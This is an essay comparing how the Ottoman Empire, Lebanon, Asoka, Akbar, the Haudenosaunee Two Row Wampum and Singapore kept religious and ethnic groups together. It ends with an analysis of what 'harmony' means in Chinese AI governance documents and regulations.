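In the eighteenth century, a growing number of Christian and Jewish merchants avoided the kadı altogether by buying European legal protection. Treaties known as capitulations let European consuls judge their own nationals and gave those nationals low customs rates. Embassies could extend the same privileges to their local interpreters, and they began selling these privileges to merchants who did no interpreting. Russia also claimed a right to speak for the whole Orthodox community, and France for the Catholics, so a patriarch who failed to persuade the sultan could now appeal to an ambassador.

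The benefits were uneven. Protected merchants could do business under European commercial law, while Muslims had to live by Islamic law. Most Christians were peasants and gained nothing from this. But in ports such as Izmir and Beirut, people could see some Christians getting rich under foreign protection while imported cloth put local weavers out of work.

Nationalism undermined the bargain with the clergy. When Greeks rebelled in 1821, Patriarch Gregory V excommunicated the rebels, but the sultan had him hanged anyway for failing to keep his people loyal. Gregory had no means of controlling people who now thought of themselves as a nation. Official recognition of a church could also feed national conflict. The decree of 1870 that created the Bulgarian church allowed a district to join it if two-thirds of the Orthodox inhabitants wished to. In Macedonia this gave Greek and Bulgarian activists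 a reason to compete for villages, and by the early twentieth century armed bands were using force to win them over.

The nineteenth-century reforms promised equal citizenship but also gave the communities written constitutions. Alkiek says the reforms abolished the millet system under European pressure. That pressure was real, since the sultan issued the edict of 1856 just before the peace conference that ended the Crimean War, and many Muslims saw it as a foreign demand. But she also quotes the Ottoman statesman Cevdet Pasha, who recalled that non-Muslims rejoiced at the edict while their patriarchs were displeased. Evidently, many of the people the old order was supposed to protect wanted something better. Cevdet also reported that some Greeks disliked equality because it put them on the same level as Jews.

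These causes strengthened one another. A Christian's new rights looked more threatening to a Muslim neighbour because Russia had demanded them, and a Greek or Bulgarian could hope for independence because a foreign army might help. Rawls's account of why a modus vivendi breaks down fits this well, since by the 1820s some communities saw a more attractive alternative and the sultan was losing the power to prevent it. It works less well for the many Christians and Jews who had no prospect of their own state and stayed loyal to the end.

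### Mount Lebanon and Damascus in 1860

Mount Lebanon had long been home to both Maronites, who are Eastern-rite Catholics, and Druze, whose religion grew out of Shi'i Islam. Until the nineteenth century its politics depended mainly on rank and family, and Maronite and Druze lords allied with each other against rival lords. After the ruling emir fell in 1840 and the two groups fought, the Ottomans and the European powers agreed to split the mountain into a northern district under a Maronite governor and a southern one under a Druze governor. This made the many Christians in the south a minority under a government now identified as Druze.

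War broke out in the spring of 1860. Druze fighters defeated the Christians and massacred thousands in towns such as Deir al-Qamar, in some cases after Ottoman garrisons had disarmed the victims. In July, Muslim crowds in Damascus attacked the Christian quarter and killed several thousand more.

The historian Ussama Makdisi argues that this kind of sectarian politics was modern, and that reformers and European diplomats helped create it by treating religion as the natural basis of government. The partition supports his argument. Still, communal organisation alone can't explain who killed whom. In Damascus the mob largely spared the Jews, who were also a separate community under Islamic rule. In the Midan, a suburb whose grain merchants did business with Christian villagers, Muslim leaders protected their Christian neighbours. Abd al-Qadir, an exiled Algerian leader, and his followers sheltered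 thousands of others. Resentment of foreign protection and new wealth explains these differences better than separate church courts do.

In Mount Lebanon, communal organisation helped cause the fighting, because the partition left each community ruling a district with the other's people in it, which made religion the thing people had to fight over. But communal organisation was also part of the settlement. From 1861 the communities shared one government under a European guarantee, with a Christian governor from outside Lebanon and a council with seats for each sect. Large-scale fighting did not return before the First World War.

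### The Armenian genocide

The Armenians had their own constitution, an assembly and a patriarch with access to ministers, but none of these protected them when the state turned against them. Massacres between 1894 and 1896, under Sultan Abdulhamid II, killed at least many tens of thousands of Armenians, and the sultan left their communal institutions in place throughout.

The Armenian genocide began in 1915 under the Committee of Union and Progress, a nationalist party that had seized full control of the government in 1913. The empire had just lost nearly all its European territory, and Muslim refugees from the Balkans were fleeing to Anatolia. In early 1914 Russia had pressed the government into accepting foreign inspectors for the Armenian provinces. Once the empire was at war with Russia, the party's leaders treated the Armenians as a national enemy. They arrested Armenian leaders in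 Istanbul in April 1915, then had men massacred across Anatolia and drove women, children and the elderly towards the Syrian desert. Estimates of the dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million. The Turkish government acknowledges mass deaths but rejects the word genocide, which most historians of the subject use.

For centuries Armenians had been able to leave their community by converting to Islam, and some now tried this to avoid deportation. In the summer of 1915 the interior ministry ordered officials to deport converts as well. It now regarded Armenians as a nation to which they belonged whatever their religion, though Muslim households absorbed many women and children, often by force. In 1916 the government abolished the Armenian constitution.

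Communal organisation did not cause the genocide. It had existed for centuries without one, and the men responsible wanted to abolish communal autonomy. Communal records made Armenians easy to identify, but a modern state could have found them through its own registers. In earlier centuries, communal organisation may have delayed such violence by giving rulers a reason to keep taxable, useful communities alive, though this is impossible to prove. The most secure conclusion is that it failed to prevent the genocide, because the state had granted Armenian institutions everything they had, and they had no court or army to turn to when the state withdrew it.

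After the war, Greece and Turkey sorted people by religion one last time. Their 1923 agreement required about 1.2 million Orthodox Christians, including some who spoke only Turkish, to leave Turkey for Greece, or to stay in Greece if they had already fled. Some 400,000 Muslims had to move from Greece to Turkey.

### Family law in Lebanon

Barkey and Gavrilis trace the legacy of the Ottoman arrangements in Egypt, Israel, Lebanon and Turkey. Turkey broke with them most sharply in 1926, when it adopted a civil code based on Switzerland's. Lebanon kept much of the Ottoman system. Its 18 recognised religious communities apply 15 different personal-status laws, which govern marriage, divorce, inheritance and similar family matters. The country has no general civil marriage law.

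Elena would recognise some of the results. Maronites can hardly ever divorce, so an unhappy spouse may join an Orthodox church or convert to Islam to do so. Some Sunni fathers without sons register as Shi'i, because Shi'i law lets daughters inherit the share that would otherwise go to the father's male relatives. Elena would do better now than in 1670, since a 1959 law gives the sons and daughters of non-Muslims equal shares of an inheritance. Leaving Islam is no longer a crime under state law, but it can still affect a person's inheritance and custody of children.

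Couples who want a civil marriage usually fly to Cyprus. The Lebanese state registers their marriage when they return, and if they later divorce, a civil judge in Beirut may have to apply Cypriot law. Two Muslims who marry abroad generally remain under the religious courts. The Lebanese system therefore offers more ways out of communal law than the Ottoman one did, but couples who can't afford the trip or get a visa still need a clergyman to marry them.

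In Lebanon, a 1936 decree issued under French rule let adults leave their religious community and foresaw that some people would live under ordinary civil law, but parliament never passed the family law they would need. In 2012 Kholoud Succarieh and Nidal Darwish removed their sects from the civil register and signed a marriage contract before a notary, arguing that the decree entitled them to do so. The interior ministry registered the marriage in 2013. Other couples followed, but a later minister refused to register their marriages and told them to marry in Cyprus. Removing one's sect also creates difficulties in public life, because Lebanon distributes parliamentary seats and many senior posts by religion and has no seats for people without a registered sect.

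## How did other non-Western orders keep different groups together?

The Ottoman sultan governed several religious communities while belonging to one of them, and he let Christian and Jewish clergy govern much of family life in their own communities. In India, the emperor Asoka told rival sects to restrain their speech about one another, and eighteen centuries later the Mughal emperor Akbar claimed to stand above all sects. The Haudenosaunee of North America remember a treaty that describes two peoples sharing a river, each steering its own vessel. Singapore's government uses laws and housing rules to maintain harmony.

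### Asoka and guarded speech

Asoka ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BC. As Livius' *Ashoka's Rock Edicts* recounts, his conquests left him sick of violence and he converted to Buddhism. He then had proclamations cut into rocks across the empire to promote *dhamma*, by which he meant qualities such as kindness, generosity and truthfulness rather than the doctrine of one religion. His subjects included Buddhists, Jains, Brahmins and Ajivikas, ascetics who believed that fate determines everything. These groups competed for followers and gifts, and disagreed about practices such as animal sacrifice, which Brahmin priests performed and Buddhists and Jains thought wrong.

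In Rock Edict XII, Asoka says that he honours all the sects with gifts but cares more that each grows in what is essential to religion. He says this growth depends on guarding one's speech, so people should not glorify their own faith or disparage another's. In the translation on Oregon State University's *The Edicts of Ashoka*, he warns that a man who does this out of devotion "seriously injures his own faith". He recommends concord because it lets people learn what others believe.

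Translators differ over how much criticism Asoka would allow. In V. A. Smith's version, which appears in Puratattva's *Edicts of Ashoka*, nobody should disparage another sect "without reason", so a good reason would make it acceptable. In Eugen Hultzsch's version, which Laddu, Dharmadhikari and colleagues quote in *Madhuvidya*, people should avoid praise and blame "on improper occasions" or keep them moderate in every case. The Greek version, from Kandahar in Afghanistan, is stricter. In a Macquarie University translation, good people try to praise their neighbours and "in no way at all to criticise" them.

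Suppose a Jain monk sees a Brahmin preparing to sacrifice a goat. Under Smith's version, he may object because he has a specific reason. Under Hultzsch's, he may object if he picks a suitable moment or keeps his temper. Under the Greek version, he should probably say nothing.

The political theorist Rajeev Bhargava thinks Asoka wanted something better than toleration, which Bhargava calls civility and "principled coexistence". Tolerating a sect means putting up with it despite disliking it and having the power to suppress it, so toleration is a favour from the strong to the weak. Asoka asks every sect to restrain itself, including the strongest. Bhargava also takes the limit on self-praise seriously, because a preacher who never mentions his rivals can still humiliate them by telling every audience that only his own followers are wise.

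David B. Wong, in his essay on soup and harmony, finds that Asoka's project resonates with the Confucian ideal. Asoka wants the sects to remain different and to learn from one another, and the guarded speech he asks of them resembles the restraint in Wong's account of accommodation. But Asoka worries about people who speak too freely, whereas Yan Ying thinks a minister does wrong to keep quiet when the duke makes a mistake. The difference is partly due to setting, since the minister wants the duke to succeed, while a monk who attacks Brahmins in front of a crowd may only be hoping to win over their donors.

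Asoka also backed his requests with officials. In another edict, which World History Commons reproduces, he says his officers have power to deal with the affairs of all sects, and that he has assigned some to the Buddhist order, some to the Brahmins and Ajivikas, and some to the Jains. He does not say in the edicts what an officer did about a preacher who broke the rule on speech, and no record of a case survives.

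Asoka was not neutral on everything, either. In Rock Edict I he forbids anyone to slaughter or sacrifice living beings "here", which some scholars take to mean the whole empire and others only the capital. Wherever the ban applied, he had already settled the argument over sacrificing the goat in favour of the Buddhists and Jains. He was also less patient with disagreement among Buddhists. He required monks and nuns who split their order to wear white robes, like laypeople, and live elsewhere.

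All this evidence comes from the king, so it shows what he wanted, not whether the sects complied. His dynasty fell about fifty years after his death, and no later ruler is known to have appointed officers for the sects as he did.

### Akbar and the king above the sects

Akbar, who reigned from 1556 to 1605, was a Muslim ruling a mostly Hindu population. He stopped taxing Hindu pilgrims in 1563, and most historians think he abolished the jizya, the poll tax on non-Muslims, in 1564. He had political reasons, because he was bringing the Rajputs, Hindu warrior clans of northern India, into his army and marrying into their families.

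In 1575 the Mughal emperor Akbar opened a hall for religious debate, the Ibadat Khana, at his capital, Fatehpur Sikri. Sunni scholars argued there first, and Shi'i, Hindu, Jain, Zoroastrian and Jesuit speakers joined later. *Akbar and the Politics of Inclusion* (2026), on the blog Rezavi's Blast from the Past, describes the hall as a place where people could test claims to truth through dialogue instead of asserting them by authority. The debates did not bring the scholars closer together, but they helped Akbar see how much the Muslim jurists disagreed. In 1579 several leading jurists signed a declaration that let him choose between their opinions when they differed.

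Akbar's courtiers called his policy *sulh-i kull*, or "peace with all". Gommans and Huseini (2022), in *Neoplatonism and the Pax Mongolica in the making of ṣulḥ-i kull*, argue that a small group of Neoplatonists at court introduced the term in the 1590s. Neoplatonists held that everything flows from a single divine source. Peace with all became the empire's ethos only in the next century. If Gommans and Huseini are right, Akbar had dropped the jizya about thirty years before anyone used the term for his policy. The idea of *sulh-i kull* is therefore better evidence of how his courtiers defended him than of why he acted.

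The main defender was Abu'l-Fazl, Akbar's friend and official chronicler. He reasoned that God gives life and food to people of every religion, and that a king receives his authority as a light from God. A king should therefore care for all his subjects as God does, and would fail in his office if he favoured a single sect. Dawn's *Abu al-Fazl* explains that he distinguished the true king from the selfish one. Both have a treasury, an army and servants, but the true king uses them for his subjects' welfare. The true king may also change outdated customs. Dawn gives the example of Akbar abolishing the burning of widows, though his order seems to have forbidden it only when the widow was unwilling.

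Rezavi's Blast from the Past describes this as a social contract and adds that Abu'l-Fazl did not regard the ruler's authority as a gift from God. Abu'l-Fazl described taxes as a kind of payment for the king's protection, which fits the idea of a contract. But he also wrote of kingship as divine light, and according to Dawn he held that people should accept all of a true king's actions without question. If that is right, the king had duties to his subjects but they could not enforce them, and a Hindu who decided that the king was selfish rather than true could appeal only to the king himself.

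A ruler above the sects could still do things an Ottoman sultan could not. The chronicler Abd al-Qadir Badauni, who disliked Akbar's religious policies, reports that Akbar let people change religion as they pleased and let Hindus forced into Islam return to Hinduism. An Ottoman Christian who returned to his church after converting to Islam risked death. But according to Badauni, Akbar also put peace between communities ahead of a woman's choice, ordering that a Hindu woman who became a Muslim for love be taken from her husband and returned to her family.

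Akbar's successors were free to change the policy, and his great-grandson Aurangzeb brought the jizya back in 1679. The historian Khafi Khan, writing some decades later, says that Hindus in Delhi crowded the road to the mosque to protest and that Aurangzeb had elephants driven through them. After Aurangzeb died in 1707, his successors dropped the tax, restored it and dropped it again. Historians disagree about whether Aurangzeb reimposed the tax mainly out of piety, to raise money, or to rally Muslims during his wars with Hindu rulers.

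Aurangzeb rejected Akbar's approach but still appointed Hindus to high office. By the historian M. Athar Ali's count, Hindus made up about a fifth of the higher nobility under Akbar and nearly a third in the last decades of Aurangzeb's reign, when he needed Maratha and Rajput commanders. Powerful Hindus could therefore bargain for a share in government, but a Hindu weaver had nothing to bargain with and depended much more on who was emperor.

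### Two vessels on one river

Asoka and Akbar decided how their own subjects should live together, whereas the Haudenosaunee tradition starts from two peoples with no common ruler. The Haudenosaunee Confederacy, whose homeland is in what is now New York State, unites the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca nations, and the Tuscarora, who joined in the 1720s. Each nation runs its own affairs, and a Grand Council of chiefs chosen by the clan mothers handles shared ones.

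According to tradition, the Haudenosaunee and the Dutch made a treaty in 1613 and recorded it in a belt of wampum, or shell beads. Two purple rows run along the white belt. One stands for a Haudenosaunee canoe and the other for a Dutch ship, each carrying its people's laws and customs. The vessels travel down a river side by side, and neither crew tries to steer the other's vessel.

*The Two Row Wampum Treaty of 1613*, a lecture handout (Hermeling, 2026), gives a Haudenosaunee account of how the Haudenosaunee and the Dutch settled their relationship. The Dutch proposed that the Haudenosaunee call them "Father" and be called "Son". The Haudenosaunee refused, because a father can tell his son what to do, and suggested "Brothers" instead. They noticed that the Dutch had a church, kings and queens, while they had a longhouse, chiefs and clan mothers. They concluded that the two peoples were truly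 different and decided to live in peace.

#### The forged document and the tradition

A written version of the treaty also exists, but it is almost certainly a fake. It is in Dutch, is dated 1613 and is named Tawagonshi after the place where the parties supposedly met. L. G. van Loon, a doctor and collector, published it in 1968. Charles Gehring, William Starna and William Fenton called it a forgery in 1987, and a special issue of the *Journal of Early American History* revisited the question in 2013. In ICT's *The Disputed Myth, Metaphor and Reality of Two Row Wampum*, the Mohawk historian Darren Bonaparte agrees that it is forged and points out that one of the supposed Mohawk signatories has the name of a village.

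The Onondaga Nation publishes the historian Robert Venables's reply to the 1987 article. Gehring, Starna and Fenton had said that the document could affect current legal questions, such as whether one Haudenosaunee nation can transfer land without the Grand Council's approval. Venables asks whether only experts who deny the evidence should decide what courts may hear, especially when oral tradition contradicts them. He is right that the legal stakes are not evidence against the document, though they don't support it either, and the case for forgery rests on its language and names.

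Rejecting the document does not rule out a treaty. *Journal focuses on history of 400-year-old Two Row Wampum* (2013) reports that the scholars in the special issue accept that there was an agreement, though probably not before 1621, when the Dutch government chartered its West India Company and authorised it to make alliances. Before then the Dutch on the Hudson were private traders. IHARE, a history education group, quotes the conclusion that whatever such traders arranged could not be a treaty between sovereign peoples. Bonaparte thinks that the articles support the oral tradition less well than the journal's editors claim. Paul Otto's article suggests that purple beads did not become common until the 1630s, which is evidence against a belt from 1613 but not against an early agreement that people later recorded in a belt.

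Haudenosaunee speakers described an old friendship with the Dutch long before van Loon published anything. At a conference in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, in 1744, the Onondaga speaker Canasatego told colonial officials that his people had tied the first Dutch ship to bushes on the shore, then moved the rope to a tree and later to a great rock as they came to like the Dutch better. Other speakers described the rope turning into a chain, which both sides had to polish by meeting regularly. In these speeches the two peoples are separate but joined by a tie that needs upkeep. The need for upkeep brings this relationship closer to Chenyang Li's active harmony than the image of two boats that never touch would suggest.

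#### When the ship is bigger

The principle is clear about what happens inside each vessel, but it provides no rule or judge for disputes when both crews want the same stretch of river. While the Dutch, and then the British, needed Haudenosaunee furs and warriors, they had good reason to keep talking. After the American Revolution, the settlers needed the Haudenosaunee much less and wanted their land. In 1924, the Canadian government replaced the hereditary council at Grand River, the largest Haudenosaunee community in Canada, with an elected one under Canadian law.

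Canada's own courts came to decide disputes between Canada and the Mohawks. In 1988 Michael Mitchell, grand chief of the Mohawks of Akwesasne, crossed the St Lawrence from New York State with gifts for another Mohawk community, including a washing machine, blankets and Bibles. He claimed a right to bring them in duty-free. Canada claimed $142.88 in duty, and in 2001 its Supreme Court ruled for the government. In a separate opinion, Justice Binnie discussed the Two Row Wampum with respect and suggested that its modern form was a "merged" sovereignty, in which Aboriginal and other Canadians share one state. Many Haudenosaunee would say that this puts everyone under Canadian authority.

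Keeping the vessels separate can also be hard on couples who come from different ones. From 1981 the elected Mohawk council at Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, barred Mohawks who married non-Native people from living there with their spouses. The council said it was protecting a small nation's land and culture. A Quebec court ruled in 2018 that the policy was discriminatory. The ruling protected those couples, but it also overrode a Mohawk council's decision about its own community, which is the kind of interference that separate vessels are meant to prevent.

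### Harmony by statute in Singapore

Singapore relies much less on goodwill. About three-quarters of its residents are Chinese, and most of the others are Malay or Indian. Riots between Chinese and Malays killed more than thirty people in 1964, a year before independence. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Maintaining Racial and Religious Harmony* says that harmony "does not come naturally", and successive governments have passed laws to maintain it.

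Singapore passed the Maintenance of Religious Harmony Act in 1990 in response to a religious revival. *Maintaining ethno-religious harmony in Singapore* describes Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist movements that had been growing since the late 1970s, partly in reaction to evangelical Christians seeking converts. The government also worried about religious activists in politics. In 1987 it detained 22 people without trial, including Catholic church workers, and accused them of a Marxist plot. The Act therefore aims both to stop religious groups from stirring up hatred of each other and to keep religion out of politics.

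#### How a restraining order works

The Act's main tool is the restraining order. Suppose a preacher posts a video telling his followers that Hindus are enemies of the country. The Minister for Home Affairs can order him to take it down and stop him from preaching on the subject. Until the government amended the Act in 2019, the minister had to give 14 days' notice, but now the order can take effect at once.

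The preacher and his congregation can then put their side to a council of religious and lay representatives. The council makes a recommendation to the president, who may confirm, change or cancel the order. He has to follow the Cabinet's advice unless the Cabinet disagrees with the council, when he can decide for himself. The Act does not let the preacher challenge the outcome in court. The penalty for a first breach of the order is a fine of up to S$10,000, two years in prison or both, according to the National Library Board (2010).

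For less serious offences, the minister can invite someone who has wounded the feelings of another religious community to apologise to its members or join them at an interfaith event. If he does so, the minister will not refer him for prosecution. He may refuse, but he then risks a trial, so his apology is not entirely voluntary.

A second law, the Maintenance of Racial Harmony Act, extends this system to race. Parliament passed it in February 2025, and it came into force on 15 September 2026. Singapore Law Watch's *New law to protect racial harmony passed* reports that the vote was unanimous, but that seven MPs from the opposition Workers' Party voted against the accompanying constitutional amendments. The Straits Times' *Law to safeguard social cohesion to take effect on Sept 15* reports that about 300 clan and business associations will also have to disclose foreign funding and affiliations.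 A new 12-member council reviews orders under both laws.

#### A law that nobody has used

During the debate in February 2025, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the government had never issued an order under the 1990 Act. He offered this as evidence that ministers would use the new powers carefully, and added that everyone understands what the law forbids.

But ministers have used the Act without issuing orders. Hinduism Today (2001) reported that the government had come close to invoking it several times, against religious leaders who mixed religion with politics or disparaged other faiths. Police and Internal Security Department officers summoned and warned these leaders, who then stopped. The warnings were milder than orders, but no council reviewed them and no president confirmed them, so the public cannot judge whether they were fair. The government cites these safeguards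 in the Act's defence, but no preacher has yet benefited from them.

It is also unclear how much of Singapore's peace is due to the Act. The country had gone two decades without a serious racial riot before Parliament passed it. Rising incomes, the police and the criminal law may all have contributed more.

#### Quotas in public housing

More than three-quarters of Singapore's residents live in public housing, and since 1989 the government has limited the share of these flats that each ethnic group may hold in a block or neighbourhood. The block limits are 87 per cent for Chinese households, 25 per cent for Malay households, and 15 per cent for Indian and other households. The neighbourhood limits are slightly lower. Once a group reaches a limit, its members can buy flats there only from each other.

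The rule is the same for everyone but burdens minorities more. An Indian family selling a flat in a block that has reached the Chinese limit cannot sell to a Chinese buyer. That rules out most of the market, so the family may have to wait longer or accept a lower price. A Chinese neighbour can sell to Chinese buyers and usually to anyone else. The government has acknowledged the problem, and in 2022 the housing board began offering to buy flats from some owners in this position.

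The quotas spread the groups out by forbidding sales that would concentrate them. It is harder to show that people who share a building become friends. This is the only one of these cases that uses rules about where people live to mix the groups. It is the opposite of the Two Row principle, because it makes separate communities harder to form.

#### The free-speech objection

Singapore's constitution protects speech and religion but allows broad exceptions. ADF International (2025), a Christian legal advocacy group, notes in a submission to the United Nations that freedom of religion does not cover acts contrary to public order, public health or morality. Much of the enforcement happens through ordinary criminal law. In 2005, for example, courts convicted three bloggers of sedition for posts attacking Muslims.

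Few critics object to punishing calls for violence. They worry more about the offence of wounding another person's religious feelings, because it gives the most power to whoever takes offence most easily. An ex-Muslim explaining why he left Islam might wound his former congregation without wishing them harm, and he may decide it's safer to keep quiet. The government answers that offensive material now spreads quickly online and could do irreparable damage before a court hears the case. That is a fair argument for acting quickly, but it doesn't explain why a court should not review the order afterwards.

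The ban on mixing religion with politics is also hard to apply. In *Maintenance of Religious Harmony Act Bill*, the opposition politician Pritam Singh reminded Parliament that two ministers had disagreed in 1990 about whether religious bodies might have to enter politics against a corrupt or tyrannical government. Singh also recalled that Shanmugam, then a backbencher, had raised the separation of powers and the risk of irrational use of executive power in that debate.

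Yan Ying valued harmony because it let ministers tell the duke that he was mistaken. By that standard, Singapore's law protects the wrong thing, because a bishop who thinks a government policy is unjust has reason to consult a lawyer before preaching about it. Asoka would probably have liked the ban on insulting other faiths, although the law does not limit how much people praise their own.

### Six orders compared

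| Order | Who sets the common rules? | Which unit governs itself? | Can an individual leave? | Who judges disputes between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian harmony (the classical ideal) | The ruler, within inherited rites | None; ministers serve one court | An official can go to another court | The ruler |
| Ottoman Empire | The sultan, within Islamic law | The religious community, often at local level | For a single case, yes; for good, usually by an irreversible conversion to Islam | The sultan's Muslim judges |
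| Asoka's India | The king | The sect, under royal officers | The edicts set no penalty for changing sect | The king and his officers |
| Akbar's India | The emperor | Religious and caste communities, in family matters | Mostly yes under Akbar, with less freedom for women | The emperor and judges he appoints |
| Two Row Wampum | Both peoples, by agreement | Each people | Yes, but it may cost a person her home | Nobody; the two sides meet in council |
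| Singapore | Parliament | Religious bodies; Muslims also have their own family court | Religion, yes; official race is harder to change | Ministers and the president for orders, courts for crimes |

In every order except the Two Row Wampum, whoever makes the common rules also judges disputes between groups or appoints the judges. Most Hindus fared better under this arrangement with Akbar than with Aurangzeb, although the institutions were much the same. Singaporeans can vote their government out, which no subject of Asoka or the sultan could do, but the same party has governed since 1959. The Haudenosaunee avoided sharing a ruler with the European settlers, so the two sides had no common judge either. Once one side became stronger, its courts began deciding disputes between them.

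The table also shows that self-government for groups and freedom for individuals are separate things. The Ottomans gave religious communities considerable self-government but gave their members little individual freedom, while Singapore does nearly the reverse. A Hindu in Singapore can become a Christian without anyone's permission, but neither community can reserve a block of flats for its own members.

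## What do Chinese AI governance documents mean by harmony?

Harmony was a slogan of the ruling Chinese Communist Party long before officials put it into documents about artificial intelligence, so Chinese readers of those documents may well think of the slogan before they think of Confucius.

Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, promised to build a "harmonious society" (*hexie shehui*, 和谐社会). In a speech in February 2005 he said that such a society would have democracy and the rule of law, fairness, honesty, vitality, stability and order, and would live in harmony with nature. He had practical reasons for the promise. Economic growth had left many farmers and laid-off workers behind, and police counted 87,000 public-order disturbances that year. In 2006 the government abolished the tax on farming, the kind of remedy Yan Ying urged on the Duke of Qi.

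The government also tightened its control of the internet. When a post disappeared, people joked that the censors had "harmonised" it. Once the censors began looking for that word too, people wrote about "river crabs" (河蟹), which sounds almost the same as "harmony" in Chinese. They were accusing the government of wanting *tong*, agreement by conformity, and calling it harmony.

The modern word *hexie* adds a character meaning "in tune" to the *he* of the classics. People use it to describe families, colour schemes and labour relations, so an official who writes *hexie* may not be thinking of Confucius. In 2012 the Party made it one of the twelve core socialist values, the official values of the party-state. Harmony is one of four goals for the nation, along with prosperity, democracy and civility. The other eight values are goals for society, such as freedom and equality, and virtues for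 individuals, such as patriotism and friendliness.

### The soup at UNESCO

Hu's successor, Xi Jinping, used the classical phrase "harmony without uniformity" in a speech to UNESCO in Paris in March 2014 (Xi 2014, *Speech by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*). He said the Chinese had long appreciated the idea, and quoted Yan Ying on soup and music. He also said that civilisations are diverse and of equal value, and that each can learn from the others. He added that nobody could imagine a world with only one lifestyle, one language and one style of costume.

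Xi left out the lines of the passage about telling a ruler that he is wrong. In the Chinese text of the speech, printed by the language-learning site Koolearn (2014), Xi quotes the lines on fish and seasoning, goes straight to the music, and ends by asking who would eat water seasoned with water and who would listen to zithers that all play one note. In the *Zuozhuan*, Yan Ying talks about rulers and ministers between the lines on food and those on music, and he uses the water and the zithers as comparisons for a courtier who approves whatever the duke approves. Xi, or whoever wrote the speech, may only have wanted a short quotation.

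David B. Wong objects that Xi asks for harmony between civilisations but leaves each one internally uniform. The speech mostly supports this objection. Xi calls a civilisation "the collective memory of a country or a nation", as if each had only one memory. He does mention the world's 2,500 ethnic groups and many religions, but he praises Buddhism for becoming Chinese over its long history in China. In 2016 he told officials that all religions in China should develop in a Chinese direction.

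Yan Ying was talking about a single court. Xi applied the idea to relations between countries, a natural subject for a head of state at UNESCO, but he dropped the original subject. *'A Peaceful, Friendly and Civilized Lion'*, a 2014 analysis, connects the speech with Beijing's growing willingness to demand that other nations respect one-party rule. On that reading, Xi was telling foreigners to accept that China differs from them and not to interfere in what Chinese citizens may say to their own government.

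### Harmony between people and machines

Two Chinese lists of AI principles from 2019 use the word *hexie* (harmony) prominently, mostly in senses that have little to do with politics. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) reports that a research academy, two universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent published the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May. One principle, "harmony and cooperation" (和谐与合作), calls for cooperation across disciplines, organisations and regions, so that developers share experience and avoid a malicious race. This harmony is between the people who govern AI. The document also calls for research to respect human privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy.

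Three weeks later, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee published its own list of eight principles, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence). The science ministry had set up the committee, as New America's *Translation* (2019) explains, and its seven members included executives from the retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii. The first principle is "harmony and friendliness" (和谐友好), and the text under that heading uses the word *hexie* once more, in the phrase *renji hexie* (人机和谐), "human-machine harmony".

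The committee does not define human-machine harmony, but the rest of the principle gives some idea of it. AI should increase the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and ethics, and serve the progress of civilisation, and nobody should abuse it. A care robot that frightened its patients or a scheduling program that exhausted delivery drivers would presumably violate the principle. The committee refers to "human values" without acknowledging that people's values conflict. The principle gives the maker of a care robot no guidance when a father and daughter want different things from the robot.

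The English translations need some care. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) has "harmony and friendliness", while the version from China Daily that the Chinese Academy of Sciences reproduces has "Harmony and Human-friendly". That difference is harmless, but two others matter more:

- Both versions have the committee calling for respect for "human rights". The Chinese is *renlei quanyi* (人类权益), "the rights and interests of humankind". The usual term for human rights, *renquan* (人权), does not appear in this principle.
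- The committee wants AI to safeguard *shehui anquan* (社会安全). DigiChina translates this as "societal security" and China Daily as "social security", which an English reader might take to mean pensions. *Anquan* covers both safety and security, so the phrase could refer to preventing accidents or to preventing unrest.

An English reader may therefore think the committee promised individuals more than it did. The promises were also unenforceable. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes the principles as "aspirational" in its entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

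The same committee followed them with more detailed ethical norms on 25 September 2021. The announcement, China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), gives the full text, with six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones. Article 1 sets the aim of promoting fairness, justice, harmony and safety (公平、公正、和谐、安全). It doesn't mention machines in connection with harmony, so the word may mean good relations in society generally. Human-machine harmony appears again in Article 3, next to an instruction to give priority to the public interest. Under the same article, people may decline an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and stop a system from running. These options protect individuals, though these norms are guidance too.

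### Core socialist values as law

China's interim measures on generative AI give harmony legal force indirectly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The measures do not use the word *hexie* (harmony), but Article 4 requires providers to uphold the twelve core socialist values, which include harmony.

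The same article specifies what providers must keep out. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote bans on content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines "national unity and social stability". These bans matter much more to a company with a chatbot than the list of values does, because it is easier to test whether an answer mentions a banned protest than whether it is harmonious.

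Pan and Xu describe how regulators apply the rules. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before launch. It must also ensure its training data are lawful, screen out illegal content, and retrain the model when some gets through. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. The measures cover services for the public in China, so a company that uses a model only internally does not have to comply.

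In an assessment under a February 2024 technical standard, the developer prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least another 500 that it should answer. When tested on questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set must cover subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups and history, so a model that refused every political question would fail. Regulators want models to answer many political questions, but within approved limits.

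Regulators have also checked compliance after launch. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive material. "Stability" in these rules is close to what Chinese internet users meant when they joked that censored posts had been "harmonised".

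### Respect between states

The 2019 committee wanted countries to reach a broad consensus on governing AI "with full respect for each country's principles and practices". China's diplomats have since made this respect a main theme of their AI policy.

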